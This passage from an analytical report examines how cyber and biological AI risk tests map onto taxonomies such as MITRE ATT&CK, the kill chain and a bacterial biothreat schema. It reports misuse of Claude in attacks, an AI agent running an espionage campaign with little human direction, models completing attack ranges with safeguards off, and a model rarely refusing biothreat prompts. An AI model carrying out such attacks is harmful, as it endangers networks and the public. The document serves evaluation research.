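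The analysis was also one version behind when Anthropic published it on 3 June 2026. MITRE's *Version History* shows that version 19 had replaced version 18 on 28 April. By June, MITRE had split Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the sample, found in 84.4% of accounts. It had also broken up Impair Defenses, the fourth most common technique, used by about 55% of accounts. Anyone who wants figures for the new entries would have to relabel the observations.

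It is also unclear what share of ATT&CK the sample covered. Guru and colleagues report 482 different entries, but they call them "sub-techniques" in one place and "techniques" in another. A footnote adds that they drew on both the Enterprise and Mobile parts. With the totals for version 18 from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each reading gives a different answer:

| What the 482 entries are | Number in version 18, Enterprise and Mobile | Share covered |
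|---|---|---|
| Sub-techniques only | 522 | 92% |
| Techniques only | 293 | impossible |
| A mixture of both | 815 | 59% |

The mixture is the most likely reading, because entries of both kinds appear in the analysis. The claim that people used Claude for all 14 tactics is correct but gives little detail. Within Defense Evasion, Guru and colleagues found 32 of the 64 techniques in the two parts.

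### Counting accounts and counting observations

Lateral movement is the tactic of going from one machine to others inside a network. In Anthropic's sample, 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for it. It made up only 0.7% of the observations (roughly 100 of the 13,873).

Both figures describe the same activity. The first is the share of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, which shows how many of these people wanted such help. Each such account counts fully, whatever else it did. The second is the share of recorded observations that involved lateral movement. It is lower because an account with one or two such observations also adds all its others to the total.

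A test writer who used these data to weight items would have to choose between shares of observations and shares of accounts. If 1,000 items were allocated by share of observations, seven would be about lateral movement. Shares of accounts would need rescaling first, because most accounts used several tactics and the shares add up to far more than 100%. Even after rescaling, lateral movement would get more items than under the first method, because one account's repeated use of a tactic would no longer add to that tactic's weight.

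The number of observations also depends on how finely an analyst divides an action. MITRE gives an example of a single procedure that falls under three entries, so one analyst could record three observations where another records one. The number of accounts is less sensitive to this choice.

Lateral movement was rare by either measure, but it predicted a high risk score better than any other technique or tactic. Anthropic scored every account from 0 to 100, and the 54 accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues also name several techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts. One of them, the use of remote services, appeared in fewer than 12 accounts, so its figure is very uncertain.

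### Breadth as a guide to risk

Security analysts often treat the use of many techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. Guru and colleagues argue that this sign is no longer reliable, because a model can give almost anyone a wide range of techniques. The median account in their sample used 16, a number they think might have pointed to a well-resourced group five years earlier.

Guru and colleagues' main evidence is a correlation of 0.27 between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score. With 832 accounts, this is very unlikely to be chance, but it is weak: the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). The trend over the year is consistent with a weak link. Between the first and second halves, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. They acknowledge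 that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Guru and colleagues also rely on an espionage operation that Anthropic made public in November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar counts, and several low-risk accounts had higher ones, yet the operation received the maximum score of 100. They attribute the difference to an AI agent that linked many stages of the attack and made decisions with little human direction.

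Version 18 of MITRE's catalogue had no entry for this behaviour. All 13,873 observations still matched existing entries, but that does not show the list was complete. The researchers had extracted tactics, techniques and procedures from the summaries, so other kinds of behaviour were unlikely to be recorded as observations.

How far this supports the argument depends on what the risk score measures. Guru and colleagues build it from three parts:

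| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the person, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Breadth is not on the list, so the score doesn't reward it directly. But the correlation is between breadth and Anthropic's own rating of how concerning an account was, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Data on the harm accounts did would be better evidence that breadth is a poor guide to danger.

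The sample may also make the correlation look weaker than it would be elsewhere, because it includes only people whom Anthropic had already banned and knew a good deal about. Breadth might distinguish such people from ordinary users better than it ranks them against each other.

The case for autonomy is more circular. For interface, the score gives the most points to direct programmatic access and agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, because these can automate actions. An operation run through an agent therefore gains points for using one. The espionage operation also broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have earned a team of human hackers many of the same points for intent and impact. A single case can't show how much of the operation's score of 100 was due to autonomy.

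Guru and colleagues checked one source of circularity by removing technical sophistication from the score. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and the top six accounts in the same order. They don't describe a similar check for the interface points, but they found that people who used only the chat interface, only direct access or only coding tools had similar risk scores, so the interface points probably don't drive the results.

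That finding makes the argument about agents harder to test. If access to an agentic tool doesn't separate high-risk accounts from the rest, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, some other factor must. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to "scaffolding", the code and tools that someone builds around a model so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. They don't report how many of the 832 accounts had built any, so readers can't compare the scores of accounts with and without it.

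The link between lateral movement and risk may also be partly circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and some similar activities carry the "highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that those activities add points to the score, the accounts that used them were bound to score higher. But it could just mean that those accounts had high scores on average.

The ranking also depends on how the score combines its three parts. It adds them, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Suppose one account has 5 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact, and another has 23, 23 and 20. Adding puts the first account ahead, by 70 to 66. Multiplying puts the second well ahead, because the first has few points for threat. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that an account would still stand out when one part was missing. Their example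 is an inexperienced user who means no harm but ends up with a working attack tool. Addition is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to look at, but a multiplied score might correlate differently with breadth.

The claim that the number of ATT&CK techniques someone uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are is reasonably well supported, and the espionage operation is a clear example. The stronger claim, that autonomous chaining sets the most dangerous attackers apart, is plausible but so far depends largely on that one operation.

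### AI in versions 19 and 20

Guru and colleagues called for new categories in ATT&CK that cut across techniques and describe autonomous behaviour, and they reported that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. Version 19, released five weeks before their analysis, had already begun to close some of the gap by including the entry on querying AI services. According to Hermes Codex, an anonymous security blog, version 19 also included a record of the espionage operation.

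MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describe new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in version 20, as well as a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Such a record documents one campaign and the techniques seen in it. It shows that MITRE is following attacks of this kind, but it is not a technique, so it does not add to the 227.

Rees counts nine additions in version 20, including Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection. In prompt injection, an attacker gets an AI system to follow instructions that its owner never intended. These two entries don't fill the gap that Guru and colleagues described, because they cover attacks on AI systems, while Guru and colleagues were concerned with attacks run by AI.

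Revisions to MITRE's catalogue change which techniques a test can be counted as covering. Version 20 added an Enterprise technique for prompt injection, so items on that subject now have a technique of their own to count towards. MITRE also has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and Cunningham (2026), a manager at the Center, describes work to expand its material on such threats.

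Adding a single entry for autonomous chaining to ATT&CK would make little difference to a coverage figure. ATT&CK lists separate behaviours, and its tactics, unlike the stages of a kill chain, have no fixed order. If MITRE added autonomous chaining as the 228th technique and a tester weighted all techniques equally, two models that differed only in whether they could link the steps of an attack by themselves would score about 0.4 percentage points apart.

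## What public cyber tests cover, by attack stage and by skill

Testers can measure a cyber test's coverage against ATT&CK, which lists things that attackers have done, or against the stages of an attack or the skills an attacker needs. The same test can look broad on one of these lists and narrow on another.

The best-known list of attack stages is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Its seven stages are reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), installation (adding software that keeps the attacker in), command and control (directing that software from outside) and actions on objectives (such as stealing data).

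Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a company that tests AI models for hacking ability and has a list of hacking skills. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sets out the version of the list that the company uses for its own tests.

| List | Main entries | Basis for the entries |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, version 20 | 15 tactics, 227 techniques | Mostly reports of real attacks |
| Cyber Kill Chain | 7 stages | A general model of how an intrusion unfolds |
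| Irregular's taxonomy | 5 skills | Evaluators' view of what to test AI systems on |

Irregular's list counts mapping a company's network as reconnaissance, whether the attacker is outside the network or already inside it. MITRE splits this work into two tactics, Reconnaissance from outside and Discovery from inside. In the kill chain, reconnaissance is only the opening stage. A test with ten tasks on mapping a network from outside and none on mapping it from inside would cover reconnaissance on Irregular's list and in the kill chain, but would miss MITRE's Discovery tactic.

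### Irregular's list of skills

Version 1.1 of the taxonomy, from April 2025, has five main skills:

- gathering intelligence about a target
- developing hacking tools and malicious software
- using tools, including ordinary programs already on the victim's machine
- operational security, which means staying hidden during an attack and hard to trace afterwards
- gaining access, either through weaknesses in software or by deceiving people.

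Irregular divides the five main skills into a dozen sub-skills but describes everything below the top level only as notable examples. A tester can therefore report coverage of the main skills, but a percentage of the sub-skills would be based on an incomplete list.

Irregular also separates a skill from a *domain*, the setting in which someone uses it. Finding a flaw in a website seen only from outside is very different from finding one in known software on an office computer. A test might cover all five skills on company networks but none on phones or industrial machinery, two of the domains Irregular mentions.

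The taxonomy leaves out general abilities such as coding, although Irregular thinks coding and hacking ability are probably closely linked in AI systems. Irregular gives three reasons for leaving them out. First, there would be no clear place to stop, since the same argument could be made for testing English. Second, many cyber tasks already test coding indirectly, for instance when a model has to write a program to read through network records. Third, other evaluators already pay enough attention to coding.

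The first reason is the best one, because a list of everything useful to a hacker would have no boundary. But where to draw the line is still a matter of judgement. Irregular kept malware development as a skill, while acknowledging that it overlaps a great deal with ordinary programming.

Planning and orchestration are also missing, on the grounds that they are not specific to cybersecurity, even though Irregular has found that weak planning often holds models back. This omission is more serious. Guru and colleagues argued that the ability to link the stages of an attack without human direction distinguishes the most dangerous users, and ATT&CK has no entry for this ability either. A test could therefore cover every entry on both lists without requiring a model to plan an attack. Irregular addresses this gap with a separate test, *CyScenarioBench*, which consists of scenarios with several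 dependent steps.

### Where attackers' costs lie

Tests can easily cover all seven stages of an attack, so a list of stages is more useful if each stage is weighted. Google DeepMind's framework weights them by their cost to the attacker. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages cheap. A model changes little by helping with a stage that was already easy.

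The framework has four steps. The researchers first chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, drawing on records of real incidents and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identified bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most, and selected tasks that test the skills needed there. The last step is to estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of each stage.

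To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Each expert estimated, for two of the attacks, how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

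| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

These figures partly support WMDP's mix of cybersecurity items. In WMDP, 63% of these items are about finding weaknesses and preparing ways to use them, roughly where Google's experts saw the largest cost. But only 1% are about reconnaissance, which the experts put at almost a fifth of the cost.

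The estimates are rough. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single case can change an average substantially. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%. The researchers also picked attacks with exceptional impact, so the costs of everyday cybercrime may be distributed differently.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's model of early 2025, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs. The model solved 11 of them. It succeeded on 40% of attempts at operational security, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. These categories are close to Irregular's skills. The framework therefore starts from attack stages but produces results by skill, and someone has to decide which skill belongs to which stage.

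The number of techniques at each stage doesn't closely match the stage's cost. Rodriguez and colleagues list 32 representative techniques that the challenges cover, sorted by stage. Exploitation has eight, twice as many as weaponisation, although the experts estimated that weaponisation costs more than three times as much. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, Valid Accounts appears under weaponisation, whereas MITRE lists it under tactics that include Initial Access and Persistence.

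Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that existing tests neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access over time). Their cost survey supports this for reconnaissance. For evasion and persistence, they rely more on Gemini's relatively high score in operational security, a skill they consider most relevant to installation and command and control. But those two stages had the lowest costs in the survey, so by the framework's reasoning, a model's help there would save attackers less than the same help with weaponisation.

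### Six benchmarks mapped to ATT&CK

In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues at KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy compared six agentic benchmarks by the share of tasks that belonged to each of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. For five of the benchmarks, they used the creators' existing labels, which covered techniques, tactics or related concepts. They labelled the sixth, MHBench, themselves from its published description.

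They then group three tactics as initial compromise (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access) and four as post-compromise (Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection). The other seven can recur throughout an attack, so they belong to neither group. The last three columns of this table come from the same study's figures for each tactic.

| Benchmark | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Other tactics | Lateral Movement alone | Tactics with any tasks |
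|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 16% | 0% | 6 of 14 |
| NYU-CTF-Bench | 7% | 25% | 68% | 0% | 10 of 14 |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 54% | 7% | 13 of 14 |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4 of 14 |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 44% | 6% | 11 of 14 |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 41% | 11% | 10 of 14 |

The percentages show how each benchmark's tasks are distributed across categories, not how much of each category they cover. For example, 47% of AI-Pentest-Benchmark's tasks are reconnaissance, but those tasks could involve every reconnaissance technique in ATT&CK or repeat the same two or three. A benchmark could also double the number of lateral movement techniques it tests, yet its percentage for lateral movement would fall if it added enough tasks in other categories.

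Lateral Movement gets little attention in all six benchmarks. Two have no tasks on it, and none gives it more than 11%. This is largely because many hacking exercises for models have a single target machine, which leaves an attacker nowhere to move. MHBench is an exception, with ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each.

It is less clear whether post-compromise work as a whole is underrepresented. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the four post-compromise tactics have about 26% of the tasks, close to the 29% they would have if every tactic had an equal share. Missotten and colleagues think they should have much more, mainly because attackers reportedly spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. That figure comes from a 2016 white paper by the security company Smokescreen, and the paper is no longer available at its original address.

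Google's experts, by contrast, estimated that the last three stages of the kill chain, which would include lateral movement, accounted for about 27% of an attack's cost. Some of the disagreement may come from one source measuring time and the other cost, since attackers can spend weeks inside a network without doing much work. The experts also had detailed descriptions of what the original attackers did, which would have spared them much of the searching that intruders do in an unfamiliar network. Neither source is strong enough to settle how much of a test should cover lateral movement.

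The choice of groups also makes GoAD look weaker on what happens after a break-in than it is. Only 10% of its tasks are in the post-compromise group, but another 80% are on Credential Access and Discovery, and much of that work takes place after the attacker has entered GoAD's simulated company network. Missotten and colleagues describe GoAD as suited to testing the later parts of an attack.

### 3CB's fifteen challenges

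3CB appears to be the broadest of the six, with tasks for 13 of the 14 tactics. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) presents it as the first benchmark designed to represent all the skills relevant to cyber offence. The benchmark has 15 original challenges, each built around an ATT&CK technique. The model works in a simulated computer system and has to find a hidden password.

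The benchmark's creators used version 15.1 of the catalogue, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques, or 637 entries in all. Fifteen challenges can't cover many of these:

| Level of ATT&CK | Entries | Most that 15 challenges could cover | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Techniques | 202 | 15 | 7% |
| Sub-techniques | 435 | 15 | 3% |

These calculations count one technique and one sub-technique for each challenge. The 15 challenges would cover 2% of all 637 entries if each counted once, or 5% if each counted for both a sub-technique and the technique above it. A model that solved all 15 would have full model coverage of the tested entries, but at least 95% of the catalogue would remain untested.

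3CB describes its challenges as a sample and invites others to extend them to all 637 entries. Because the challenges were not chosen at random, results on them can't be assumed to represent the full set. With about one challenge per tactic, a failure also doesn't show whether a model is weak at the whole tactic or only at that task.

3CB covers either 13 or all 14 of MITRE's tactics, depending on how one challenge is classified. The paper claims to cover every tactic, but its table lists no challenge under Resource Development, in which an attacker builds or obtains what an attack will need. The table puts a challenge about digitally signing a program under Defense Evasion, but the results give the same challenge the identifier of Develop Capabilities, which MITRE lists under Resource Development.

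*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find attackers' actions in Windows activity records. Its 106 recorded procedures span 12 ATT&CK tactics and 86 sub-techniques, about 18% of the sub-techniques in the version current at publication. The knowledge involved is dual-use, but the task is defensive, so a high score would be only indirect evidence of a model's ability to attack.

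### MITRE's OCCULT framework

MITRE researchers have proposed a list with more than one dimension. They began work on OCCULT, short for Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing (Infosecurity Magazine, *MITRE*), in spring 2024. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace all-or-nothing hacking puzzles with tests that relate to realistic operations.

OCCULT classifies each test by the area of capability it covers, how someone uses the model, and how much reasoning the task demands. The areas of capability follow ATT&CK's tactics. The model can serve as a source of advice, as a partner that works alongside other attack software, or as an independent operator. A test of whether a model can answer questions about lateral movement is therefore classified differently from a test of whether it can carry it out on its own.

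This makes gaps easier to see, but it also enlarges the denominator. Fourteen tactics and three kinds of use already give 42 combinations, before any division by reasoning. MITRE's team built three benchmarks as examples:

- In the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs, or TACTL, the model answers multiple-choice questions set within an attack scenario.
- In BloodHound Equivalency, the model searches an invented company's user and computer records, and the testers compare its answers with those of BloodHound, a standard tool for this.
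- In CyberLayer, the model chooses from more than 60 actions in a simulated network.

*What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), a conference presentation of the project, rated TACTL and BloodHound Equivalency as low in reasoning and CyberLayer as medium. It classed none of the three as a test of a model operating independently, so some of the most worrying combinations had no test at that point.

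TACTL is the closest of the three to a knowledge test. An expert in simulated attacks wrote the questions, and the software changes details such as names and network addresses each time so that a model can't just recall the answers. In 2024, MITRE's team said that one scenario covered all 14 ATT&CK tactics and 46 "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). That would be about 23% of the 202 techniques in ATT&CK at the time if all 46 were full techniques, or 7% of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques if some were sub-techniques.

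Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* describes a set of 30 questions covering 44 techniques, so some questions must cover more than one technique. This allows a test to cover more techniques with fewer questions, but when a model gets such a question wrong, the testers can't tell which technique it failed on.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, answered all 30 questions in the shorter set correctly and scored 91.8% on the longer set of 183, while GPT-4o scored 85.2%. But the models averaged below 50% on questions about two ways of obtaining passwords. This weakness is visible only because MITRE's team published results by technique. The scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models.

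### How items get their labels

All these figures depend on someone assigning items to entries. The simplest way is to choose an entry first and then write an item for it, as 3CB does with techniques and challenges. Each item then has an intended label, although the signing challenge shows that the label can still be ambiguous.

Labelling an existing test is harder, because its writers may not have had ATT&CK in mind. NYU-CTF-Bench is a collection of puzzles from hacking competitions, and *CRAKEN* (2025), a study of a hacking agent, gives the number of puzzles for each technique. There are 36 for running code through a flaw in a user's software, and 24 for Hijack Execution Flow, which makes a system run the attacker's code instead of its own. *CRAKEN* takes its labels from an earlier paper, so any mistakes in them would carry over.

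In Missotten and colleagues' figures, 11% of NYU-CTF-Bench's tasks count as Persistence, even though most of its puzzles involve a single machine and no long stay in a network. This may be partly because MITRE listed Hijack Execution Flow under Persistence, among other tactics. Missotten and colleagues suspect that the figure reflects how people categorised the puzzles and is a poor measure of real persistence.

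Language models can label items much faster than people can. Prandi and colleagues used one to sort nearly 195,000 questions, but into only 22 broad categories, whereas ATT&CK has hundreds of fairly similar entries. Models' accuracy at identifying techniques in threat reports, which are written accounts of real attacks, is therefore a better guide to how often they would mislabel items.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn threat reports into playbooks, which are sequences of steps that defenders can replay to test their own systems. On average, 74% of the techniques in a playbook were also in the report (precision), but the playbooks included only 52% of the techniques in the reports (recall). About 5% of the steps had a technique identifier that doesn't exist in ATT&CK.

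Suppose a test covers 100 of ATT&CK's 227 techniques, or 44%, and a model labels its items with 74% precision and 52% recall. The model would correctly find 52 of the 100 techniques and wrongly report about 18 others. The published coverage would then be about 70 techniques, or 31%. The gap between 31% and 44% understates the labeling errors because the 18 false techniques partly offset the 48 missing ones.

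Models could well label test items more accurately than this. Writing a playbook is a different task, and some techniques were missing only because another step in the playbook already served the same purpose. A threat report may also describe dozens of techniques, while a test item usually involves one or two. But a short question gives less context than a report. A tester using a model to label items should therefore have people label a sample first, including plenty of rare entries, and publish the model's error rates alongside the coverage figure.

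Human labels only partly solve this problem. Virkud and colleagues found that security vendors' analysts assigned different techniques to near-identical detection rules, so a model and a person can disagree without either being wrong. Publishing every item's label, as Missotten and colleagues did, at least lets others check the count.

### Tests of linked stages in 2026

The benchmarks in Missotten and colleagues' study mostly test the parts of an attack separately. Since then, the most informative public results have come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published results from several ranges.

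AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a 32-step attack on a company network, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same limit on how much text each could process. Raising that limit tenfold improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models completed only one or two steps.

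Those results were out of date within months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Achieve Breakthroughs in Autonomous Cybersecurity Tasks*, a summary of press coverage, reports later success in six of ten attempts on the same range and three of ten on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance, but solving Cooling Tower for the first time is a clear advance.

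AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the 32-step network, and AISI didn't plant a way in. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

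Ranges test the planning that Irregular's taxonomy leaves out and the movement between machines that most older benchmarks lack. They are less useful for measuring coverage because a model that gets stuck at step 10 of 32 never attempts the other 22. It might have managed many of them if it had started further along, but its score doesn't measure that. Separate tasks avoid this problem, so the two kinds of test work best together.

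Ranges are also hard to map onto a list of techniques. A range with 32 steps doesn't necessarily cover 32 techniques, because several steps may use the same one. Where the builders have planted no route, as in Zero Energy, they can't know in advance which techniques a successful attack will use. Two models could solve the range by different paths, so a tester would have to label the record of each run to find out which techniques it covered.

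An overall cyber score can come from tests of a single skill. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the arrangements for running it allowed only some cyber tests. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, all about developing exploits for software flaws. The institutes gave this score a wider margin of error, but it still measures ability in one skill, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas.

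## Lists of biological and chemical knowledge

Evaluators can measure how much of cybersecurity a test covers by checking its items against ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Biology and chemistry have no similar public list. MITRE draws on reports of real break-ins, which are common, whereas large biological and chemical attacks are so rare that there is little to catalogue. A detailed list could also be hazardous. ATT&CK mostly describes what attackers already do, so attackers learn little from it, but an ordered list of everything a biological attack requires could help someone carry out a first one.

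The existing public lists are short or very broad. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which classifies ways of misusing AI agents that do biological research, looks most like ATT&CK. It has 10 tactical categories and 22 techniques, about a tenth as many techniques as ATT&CK, and describes them without operational detail. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, lists just two phases: planning and design, then physical execution.

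### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

The main published attempt at a fuller list is the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, described in three papers from December 2025. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, derived it from a threat model for preparing and carrying out an attack with bacteria. They left viruses for later work, and the schema does not cover chemistry.

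The list has four levels. Categories are broad areas of activity, and elements are the parts of a category. Tasks are the specific activities within an element. Queries are questions an attacker might ask to complete a task.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 13% |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 7% |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 10% |
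| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 20% |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 20% |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 8% |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 13% |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 2% |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7% |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 100% |

Ten biosecurity experts, with backgrounds that included the FBI, U.S. intelligence and medical research, commented on a draft of the categories and elements and then listed the tasks. The researchers asked them to leave out anything that applied equally to other kinds of terrorism. The researchers also asked for activities that would stay much the same for at least five years, so the list should need less upkeep than ATT&CK but could miss a method that depends on new technology.

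The entries also rest on different evidence. An entry in ATT&CK usually records something an attacker did, while a task in the Schema records what experts think an attacker would need to do. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved has ever planned such an attack. They relied on past cases and deduction, and they accept that a real attacker might find a route they did not think of.

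The Schema was built in response to three complaints about earlier tests such as WMDP. The first is that scattered questions can obscure a model's knowledge of a single task. If a model answers only a quarter of the questions correctly, but those answers together explain one task almost completely, its low overall score would understate the danger.

Their second complaint is that WMDP seems to be designed around sophisticated attackers, although unskilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and would gain more from a model's help. For this reason, eight of the 15 people who wrote queries had little or no technical training in biology. At least three people wrote queries for each task, and five wrote them for tasks where the experts thought a model could help most. The number of queries per task therefore partly reflects the experts' expectations.

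The third complaint is that much of what an attacker needs to know isn't biology. The Schema has whole categories for this other knowledge, but the researchers removed many of the queries about it. Reviewers started with 2,991 queries, removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside those that concerned terrorism in general, which left 1,361. The remaining queries would not show whether a model could give an attacker substantial practical help with the general aspects of terrorism, though the researchers may use the removed queries in other safety tests.

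### From queries to a benchmark

A query doesn't fix the words that a tester gives the model, so it is not yet a test item. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from three sources: people writing them on a website, red-teaming exercises and existing benchmarks. They linked the prompts to the Schema, removed duplicates, checked whether each one could reveal uplift, and did general quality control. About one in seven remained, and these 1,010 prompts make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3.

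The check for uplift has a large effect on what B3 covers. A prompt passed only if an ordinary web search did not easily answer it, for one of four reasons:

- The information might not be on the web at all.
- The question was too complex for simple searches.
- Finding everything would take a long time, possibly hours.
- The search gave a wrong answer.

B3 concentrates on what a model might add to a search engine. A good answer on B3 is therefore more informative than a correct answer on WMDP, because anyone could look up some of WMDP's answers. But B3 doesn't measure whether a model knows everything a task requires. If a task required ten pieces of knowledge and eight were easy to find online, B3 would test at most the other two.

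### The trial run

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried B3 on one open-source model. They don't name the model, because it refused so few prompts that they considered the result dangerous to publicise. It refused about 8%, but the researchers had tried to keep refusals low to get more answers to rate. An ordinary user might well get more refusals.

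Fifteen experts each rated between 200 and 400 of the answers. They gave scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard (which the paper calls "safety", although a high score means danger). The researchers set two thresholds on these scales, 6 for a cautious reader and 8 for a more tolerant one.

| Rating | Average | At or above 6 | At or above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3 | 88% | 63% |
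| Completeness | 4.8 | 42% | 13% |
| Hazard | 3.4 | 18% | 5% |
| All three at once | – | 10% | 1% |

The model was usually accurate but often left things out, and the experts considered most of its answers fairly safe. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ on the cautious thresholds. The same answers could support a figure of 88% or 1%, depending on which rating and threshold a reader chooses. Nobody used the answers in the trial, so the researchers inferred uplift from the failure of web searches instead of measuring it.

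Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It reports that 124 of 942 rated answers, or 10.1%, passed the cautious threshold on a combined risk score, but 124 is 13% of 942. The percentages for the nine categories fit a larger total. In one category, for example, 5.6%, 77.8% and 94.4% of answers passed various thresholds, which is consistent with 18 answers. Estimating the number of answers in every category this way gives 1,228 in all, and 124 is 10.1% of that.

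The larger total is plausible because the researchers pooled two runs, and the same prompt could name different bacteria in each run. The pooling also means the number of rated answers doesn't show how many of B3's 1,010 prompts they cover.

The formula for the combined score seems to contain a misprint too. As printed, it multiplies five times the hazard rating by half the product of accuracy and completeness, before adjustments for factors such as novelty. The average ratings would then give a score of about 300, but the published average is 33. Adding the two parts instead gives about 35, with a maximum of 100, so a plus sign was probably intended. On that reading, a perfectly accurate and complete answer with no hazard would get 50 points, not far below the cautious threshold of 55.

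Ackerman and colleagues found no drastic differences between categories. The share of answers above the cautious threshold ranged from 3% to 19%, but the categories with the lowest and highest shares had only about 29 and 62 answers. In the smallest category, with 18 answers, a single answer changes the result by more than five percentage points. B3 covers all nine categories, but for some it gives only a rough idea of what the model can do.

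Disagreement between the raters is harder to judge because the researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. They say this hardly changed the medians, but it would also make the experts seem to agree more than they did. The spread of ratings would have been useful for hazard, which depends heavily on opinion.

### Threats, courses and laboratory skills

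Testers can build a list from a threat model, from what students learn, or from what scientists do in a laboratory, and each source leaves out something different.

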